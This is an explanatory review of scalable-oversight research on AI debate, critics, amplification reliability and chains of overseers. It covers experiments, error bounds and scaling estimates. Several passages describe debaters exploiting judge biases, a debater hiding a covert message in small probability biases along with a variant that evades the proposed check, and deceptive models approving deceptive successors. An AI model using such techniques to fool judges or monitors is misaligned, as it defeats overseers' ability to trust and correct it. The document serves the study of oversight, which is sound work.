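In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. They recorded each judge's answer before and after reading the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

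Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where one model argues for an assigned answer and has no opponent, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points lower. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance with roughly 90 and 80 people in the two groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can change false beliefs than that it beats consultancy.

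The results for language models varied widely. The table shows accuracy for judges without any planted beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The first five models were still much more accurate than people after the debate, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. People improved more partly because they had more to learn.

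Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, so the debate strengthened the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. These figures may partly reflect how strictly each model followed its instructions, since the prompt told it both to hold the belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

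According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in theory that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Groups of people who voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting more, were 65.3% accurate. Increasing a panel of language model judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

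Discussion could make model juries worse. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge adopted it 17.7% of the time. Discussion helped seven-member panels of five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The prompts for those panels also assigned different personas, so the improvement may not come from model diversity alone.

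### Which errors a critic removes

For training, the type of error a judge makes matters as well as the number of errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures how well weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and visual logic problems. In its version of debate, a critic decides whether it agrees with the proposed answer and argues for its view. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

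Debate improved judges' performance, measured by macro-F1, for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
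| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the false-pass rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false-fail rate stayed roughly the same. A drop of this size can make a pass much stronger evidence that an answer is correct. If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 3. Reducing the false-pass rate to 20% raises it to 4.5.

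Elasky and colleagues explain why the pairs differed with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's argument instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

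Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts, so one independent critique would give a similar reward with less compute. This result applies to critics that had not trained against the judge.

### When the debaters train against the judge

To test what happens when the judge errs systematically, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. Alice's reward was the share of judge verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

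The critic delayed exploitation of the judge. Verdicts tracked correctness for much longer than without one, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

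Some of this stability may come from slower training. With two players, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both changes could delay exploitation even if Bob's criticisms were useless. A run without a critic but with the same slower updates for Alice would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of Bob's criticisms.

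Bob can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured longer text. A judge that rejects nearly every answer passes few wrong ones but gives Alice almost no information about which are correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues report that in a concurrent study by Wells and others, critics learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver became more accurate.

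### Why the experiments disagree

Some debates give the judge facts it could not otherwise see, while others only help it examine an answer it already has. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a story hidden from the judge. The table compares this study with later ones.

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacks | Comparison | Result of debate |
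|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | People and language models | The text containing the answer | Consultancy | Better verdicts, with people the most accurate judges |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the topic | Their own earlier answers | Significant improvement |
| Carro and colleagues | Eight language models | Often little, as most already know the facts | Their own earlier answers | One significant gain and one significant loss |
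| Elasky and colleagues | Language models | The ability to check the answer reliably | Consultancy | Improvement in three of five pairs |
| Kenton and colleagues | A language model | The ability to check the answer reliably | Training without a critic | Slightly higher and more stable accuracy |

A judge that can't see the source text starts near chance accuracy, and each quotation can give it new information. Carro and colleagues' language-model judges often knew the facts already, so a persuasive false argument could lower their accuracy as much as a true one raised it. This also explains why people were the best judges in the 2024 study but mostly did worse than the models in the later one, where prior knowledge mattered more.

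The consultancy baselines also differ. In Carro and colleagues' version, the model had to defend a false statement half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the model defend the answer it had chosen, so a judge who simply agreed with it would often be right. An improvement over one kind of consultancy doesn't imply an improvement over the other, and neither result shows that debate is better than letting the judge answer alone.

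The effect of rebuttals also varied between experiments. They added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested single verdicts, but when Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge in training, letting Alice reply made up for the judge's weakness. Replies may matter more once Bob has learned which objections persuade the judge.

None of the human studies trained debaters against human judges. They measured the errors judges make when given ordinary or deliberately designed arguments. These errors are likely to be less harmful than the ones debaters would learn to exploit over many rounds of training.

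### What else a debate can convey

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still pick up beliefs that the debater chose to encourage for reasons unrelated to the verdict. Suppose Alice argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. She could prove this with several pieces of evidence, and she selects those that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also conclude that the maintenance company is to blame, which nobody debated.

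*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this possibility for doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, Alice states a probability at each step, and Bob can challenge only errors large enough for the judge to detect. Alice can use smaller errors to send a message. Let $Q$ be $+1$ if she wants to suggest neglected maintenance and $-1$ if she doesn't. At each step she adds $\Delta Q$ to her honest estimate, where $\Delta$ is too small for Bob to challenge successfully.

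For a procedure that is $K$-Lipschitz, the theorem allows any $\Delta$ below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Alice then wins almost as often as she would with honest estimates. Over $T$ steps, the information that the transcript reveals about $Q$ is at least proportional to

$$\min\{1,\Delta^2T\}.$$

For $K=1$, the largest safe bias is about 0.0004. Alice would therefore need a few million steps to reveal most of the message, ignoring constant factors. The danger is greatest in very long debates, where scalable oversight would also save the most human effort.

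Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over the last $W$ steps. If Alice always errs in the same direction, her errors add up, while random errors tend to cancel. The new check catches a constant bias of at least $1/(d\sqrt W)$, so it narrows Alice's range only when $W$ exceeds 256. The judge must do more work as $W$ grows.

This covers only a bias that keeps the same direction. Alice could instead raise one probability and lower the next when $Q=+1$, and do the opposite when $Q=-1$. Her average error would then stay near zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message.

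## Does amplification shrink a verifier's errors or multiply them?

Amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent with an incentive to expose mistakes. If one copy of the model answers a subquestion wrongly, the mistake can pass unnoticed into the combined answer and then into the next version of the model.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a system checks whether a long proof is valid by splitting it in half, splitting each half again, and continuing for seven levels. A copy of the model then judges each of the $2^7=128$ short passages. If each judgment is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 128 are right with probability $0.99^{128}\approx0.28$.

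If the system accepts a proof only when every passage passes, it will reject 72% of valid proofs. It will accept an invalid proof only if the copy that reads the flawed passage misses the flaw, which happens 1% of the time. In a calculation where any wrong subanswer changes the result, the same error rate would make 72% of answers wrong. If the conclusion depends only on the majority of subanswers, a few errors usually don't change it.

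Errors on different passages may also be related. Aksu gives bounds that hold for any relationship between them. If step $i$ is right with probability $\rho_i$, then

$$1-\sum_i(1-\rho_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all steps right})\ \le\ \min_i\rho_i.$$

If copies of a verifier each check one step of a 128-step proof with 99% accuracy, the share of proofs checked without error can be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the copies all misread the same definition in 1% of proofs and make no other mistakes. It is 0 if the errors are spread out so that at least one copy makes a mistake on every proof.

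To reduce the errors, the system can ask three copies about each passage and take the majority answer. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong with probability $3(0.01)^2-2(0.01)^3\approx0.0003$, and all 128 majority answers are right about 96% of the time. If the three copies share every error, the majority answer is wrong as often as a single copy's.

| How the system reviews a valid proof | Chance that it accepts the proof |
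|---|---|
| One judgment per passage | 28% |
| Majority of three per passage, independent errors | 96% |
| Majority of three per passage, a tenth of the errors shared | 85% |
| Majority of three per passage, all errors shared | 28% |
| Three complete reviews, majority of the final verdicts | 19% |

Even a few shared errors limit how much voting can help. In the third row, all three copies err together on 0.1% of passages. More votes would remove the other errors but not these, so the chance of acceptance could never exceed $0.999^{128}\approx0.88$. Aksu proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

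The method in the last row uses as many model calls as those in the three rows above it, but it votes too late, after the reviews are complete. Each complete review of a valid proof is right only 28% of the time, so a majority of three is right even less often.

### Reliability amplification

In iterated amplification, the combined system trains a new model, copies of that model form the next combined system, and so on. Suppose each combined system needs all ten of its copies to behave well, and each copy in the first system behaves badly 1% of the time, independently of the others. If each new model fails as often as the system that trained it, the combined system fails about 10% of the time after one round, 63% after two, and almost always after three.

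In 2016, Paul Christiano named the problem of preventing this "reliability amplification". The aim is to turn a policy that is rarely bad into one that is bad far less often, without losing much of its ability. In his model, an agent drawn at random behaves well on every input with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and is an adversary with probability $\varepsilon$.

His scheme draws three agents and lets them discuss the problem. Each agent then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, at least two of the three agents are adversaries only about 0.03% of the time, and the scheme isn't designed to handle those cases. Exactly one is an adversary about 3% of the time. If the system then picked one of the three proposals at random, regardless of votes, it would pick the adversary's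 a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%.

The vote therefore helps only if well-behaved agents recognise good proposals better than chance. The failure rate falls to about 0.3% if the adversary's proposal wins in one of ten such cases, and to 0.03% if it never wins.

Whether this is enough depends on the starting failure rate $\varepsilon$. Suppose each round combines ten agents and then takes a majority vote, computed without error, among three such groups. Combining raises the failure rate to about $10\varepsilon$, and voting reduces it to about $3(10\varepsilon)^2=300\varepsilon^2$. The round lowers the failure rate only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/300$. A rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round, but a rate of 1% rises to 2.6%. With the same thirty agents, voting on each of the ten answers before combining them would give a failure rate of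 about $30\varepsilon^2$ and raise the threshold to about $1/30$.

Christiano expected that real votes would often reduce failures only by a constant factor. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification raises ability by $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while a vote lowers ability by $\Delta$ and divides the failure rate by $R$. Combining the two can improve both ability and reliability if

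$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

For example, suppose amplification adds 1 unit of ability per round but makes failures ten times as common, and each vote cuts the failure rate to a third. Keeping the failure rate constant then takes about 2.1 votes per round. If each vote reduces ability by 0.3 units, the system still gains 0.37 units per round. If each vote reduces it by 0.5 units, the system gets weaker. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

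### Why this is harder than redundant computing

Engineers often run a computation three times and take the majority result. This works because computers that function correctly all produce the same result. An agent choosing an action may have many good options, so copies of it may not produce a majority. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, nothing singles out the bad answer, and its probability stays at 1%.

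A series of decisions adds another difficulty. Suppose agent A's first action wins the vote because it begins a clever ten-step plan that only A understands. If A later fails, B and C can't continue the plan. So the agents need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. An adversary much more capable than the other two could support whichever of their proposals contains a mistake too subtle for them to notice. Finally, discussing proposals takes time away from the problem itself, so the vote may lower the quality of every proposal.

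### Security amplification

Christiano's model assumes that a well-behaved agent behaves well on every input. A verifier with systematic errors doesn't fit this description, because on some inputs it almost always fails. One commenter on his proposal objected that voting increases failures on such inputs. If each of three agents independently fails on an input 90% of the time, the majority fails 97% of the time. Voting reduces failures only on inputs where each agent fails less than half the time.

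Christiano agreed that reliability amplification doesn't cover these inputs. He treats them as a separate problem, security amplification, where the aim is to make bad inputs much harder to find. He prefers to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than what share of inputs are bad, because an attacker, or a training process that rewards approval, will search for them.

The commenter also asked where the remaining failures would come from. If no input can make a well-behaved agent behave badly, it is unclear why a randomly drawn agent would ever be bad. Perhaps an occasional training run goes wrong. Three agents from separate runs would then fit the model, but three copies from one run would all be good or all be bad, so a vote among them would achieve nothing.

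Christiano suggested meta-execution, in which no copy of the model sees the whole input, as a method of security amplification. Suppose a reviewer accepts any proof that contains a certain phrase. Under meta-execution, one copy reads a single word, and others work with abstract descriptions of how the words fit together, so no copy reads the phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase in their messages to each other. The copies can make that difficult by varying their wording at random, even if they don't know which phrase is dangerous.

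Splitting the input doesn't remove errors in judging the smallest pieces. A model that always accepts an invalid exchange of a limit and an integral will still accept it when given that step alone. Christiano acknowledged that some intuitive judgments can't be divided further, and later added that meta-execution can't work on its own.

### Checking every node

Aksu's 2026 preprint analyses a tree of questions in which each node splits its question into $b$ subquestions and combines the answers. A node is right only if all its subanswers are right and it combines them correctly, which it does with probability $\rho_c$. If the questions at the bottom get right answers with probability $p$, the reliability of a tree with $d$ levels of splitting is

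$$r(d)=\rho_c\,r(d-1)^b,\qquad r(0)=p.$$

With $b=3$, $p=0.55$ and $\rho_c=0.9$, reliability falls to 15% after one level, 0.3% after two, and less than one in ten million after three.

The remedy is to check each node's answer before passing it up the tree. If each of $N$ nodes makes an error of its own with probability at most $\eta$, the whole tree fails with probability at most $N\eta$, even if the errors are correlated. A tree with four levels of subquestions below the root and three subquestions per node has 121 nodes, so for this bound to guarantee an overall failure probability of at most 1%, each node's error probability must be at most about 0.008%.

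In Aksu's example, verifiers pass 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. If 55% of answers are correct before verification, passes from seven such verifiers reach the target. The number of verifiers needed per node grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

However, the seven verifiers' errors at a node must be conditionally independent. If the seven are identical copies, each node is right only 83% of the time, and the chance that all 121 nodes are right is about one in six billion, assuming errors at different nodes are independent.

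The checks also reject most correct answers. Seven independent verifiers all pass a correct answer only $0.8^7\approx21\%$ of the time, so the model has to produce about nine candidates per node, or more than 1,000 for the tree.

Aksu concludes that decomposition can stay reliable at any depth if and only if an informative verifier exists, meaning one whose likelihood ratio is above 1. The "only if" is too strong, because majority votes restored reliability in the proof example without a separate verifier. Aksu's own theorem on voting shows that this works whenever independent answers are right more than half the time. At 55% accuracy, however, each node in the tree would need roughly 1,400 independent votes.

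A verifier must also remain informative for the answers it actually receives. If the model learns which wrong answers pass, the relevant false-pass rate rises from the original 20% to the highest the model can achieve. Once that rate reaches 80%, a pass provides no information. Obfuscated arguments cause a similar problem because no feasible check can identify which subclaim is false.

### Amplifying weak critics

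A system can also compare several candidates for each step. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that even weak preferences between candidates can be enough. In its protocol, a model proposes $k$ candidates for the next step. A critic examines each candidate $m$ times, and a single rejection eliminates it. A comparator then judges every remaining pair $r$ times, and the system takes the candidate that wins the most pairings.

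A candidate is useful if it makes progress and keeps a correct solution within reach. Suppose each critic call rejects a bad candidate with probability at least $\beta$ and never rejects a useful one. Suppose also that the comparator prefers a useful candidate to a bad one with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$. The chance that a step goes wrong is then at most

$$P(\text{no useful candidate})+k^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

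If a critic catches half of the bad candidates and a comparator is right 70% of the time, then $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$. With eight candidates, ten critic calls on each and 53 votes on each pair, the second term is about 0.0009. If each candidate is independently useful 70% of the time, the first term is below 0.0001. Error probabilities add up over the steps, so a task with 50 steps fails less than 5% of the time.

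This result requires independence only between repeated critic calls on the same candidate and between repeated votes on the same pair, and the votes must not reuse the critic's randomness. Errors at different steps may be correlated. Sampling a language model afresh each time satisfies these conditions. The result also makes a much stronger assumption, that $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are positive for every bad candidate. If the comparator reliably prefers proofs with an invalid exchange of limits, $\sigma$ is negative for those proofs, and more votes make the wrong choice more likely.

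False rejections also weaken the guarantee. If each critic call rejects a useful candidate with probability $\gamma$, the bound for every step increases by $m\gamma$. With $m=10$ calls and $\gamma=1\%$, that adds 10 percentage points per step, which makes the bound useless for a task with 50 steps.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove a formal version of Christiano's example with 99 good answers and one bad one. If the model proposes all 100 equally often, whichever one is bad, drawing more samples doesn't help the selector identify the bad one. The selector needs other evidence, such as test results.

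Being able to check the finished answer isn't always enough either. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, but it may be very hard to tell whether the digit you just entered still allows a solution. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, some tasks have an efficient check for finished answers but no efficient critic for the steps.

They tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and the critic and comparator selected a correct one on 76.4%. On most of the remaining tasks, all eight attempts were wrong, so no verifier could have selected a correct one.

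With one comparator vote per pair, the success rate was 75.5%. Three votes raised it to 76.2%, and further votes added little. If the comparator had been better than chance on every pair, more votes should have brought the rate closer to 79.0%. The plateau suggests that some of the comparator's errors are systematic.

Giving the comparator more information can help even when adding votes doesn't. For a different model's attempts, access to the code repository raised the comparator's average advantage over chance from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the success rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The comparator chose among finished patches in these experiments, so they don't test the bound for tasks with many steps.

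### The 2018 experiments

The original experiments on iterated amplification avoided most of these problems. Christiano and colleagues trained a small transformer on five artificial tasks without showing it the correct answers to the full questions. In one task, the model had to say where an element ends up after repeated applications of a permutation $\sigma$, a fixed shuffling of up to 64 elements. A decomposition reduces this to smaller questions:

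$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big).$$

A hard-coded program replaced the person and always split the question correctly. The simplest questions, such as where a single application sends $x$, always got a correct answer immediately. In the shortest-path task, the program also used such questions to check some of the model's subanswers, and returned a question mark if they failed.

Under these conditions, the method worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. It used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Errors still accumulated slightly, because a deeper question required several correct subanswers. But accuracy on the easiest questions soon became almost perfect, which provided reliable subanswers for the next level.

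If people replaced the program, that base would contain errors. If each lookup were wrong 1% of the time, the 63 lookups behind $\sigma^{63}(x)$ would all be right only 53% of the time. Training might remove some random errors, since a model that learns the most common answer is in effect taking a vote, but the model would also learn any systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can decompose real tasks well enough.

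### Chains of overseers

Amplification can also work through a chain, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain succeeds. They use Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system trying to defeat oversight has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

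$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each AI system has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Both depend on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on AI systems' answers. In their formal model, a system's rating in a particular game stays flat until the system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

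The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, both kinds of rating rise one for one with ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

| Steps in the chain | Ability gap per step | Overseer wins one step | Overseers win every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
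| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are each safer, but more of them have to succeed. In this example, four steps are best. Without the 400-point advantage, one step would be best, because each extra overseer would add more risk than it removes.

Engels and colleagues fitted this model to four games played by language models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate (with the judge as overseer), 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape attempt.

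Debate's figure is much higher than those for the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would reach 50% in a single step, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates for all four games fall as the gap grows.

These estimates are rough. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were deceptive only because a prompt told them to be. The calculation also extends the fitted lines without allowing for ratings to level off, and it multiplies the steps' success rates as if the steps were independent. By Aksu's bounds, if four steps each succeed 76% of the time but may be dependent, the probability that all four succeed could be anywhere from 4% to 76%.

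The chain also has no way to recover from a mistake. If one overseer approves a deceptive model, that model becomes the next overseer and can deliberately approve a deceptive successor.
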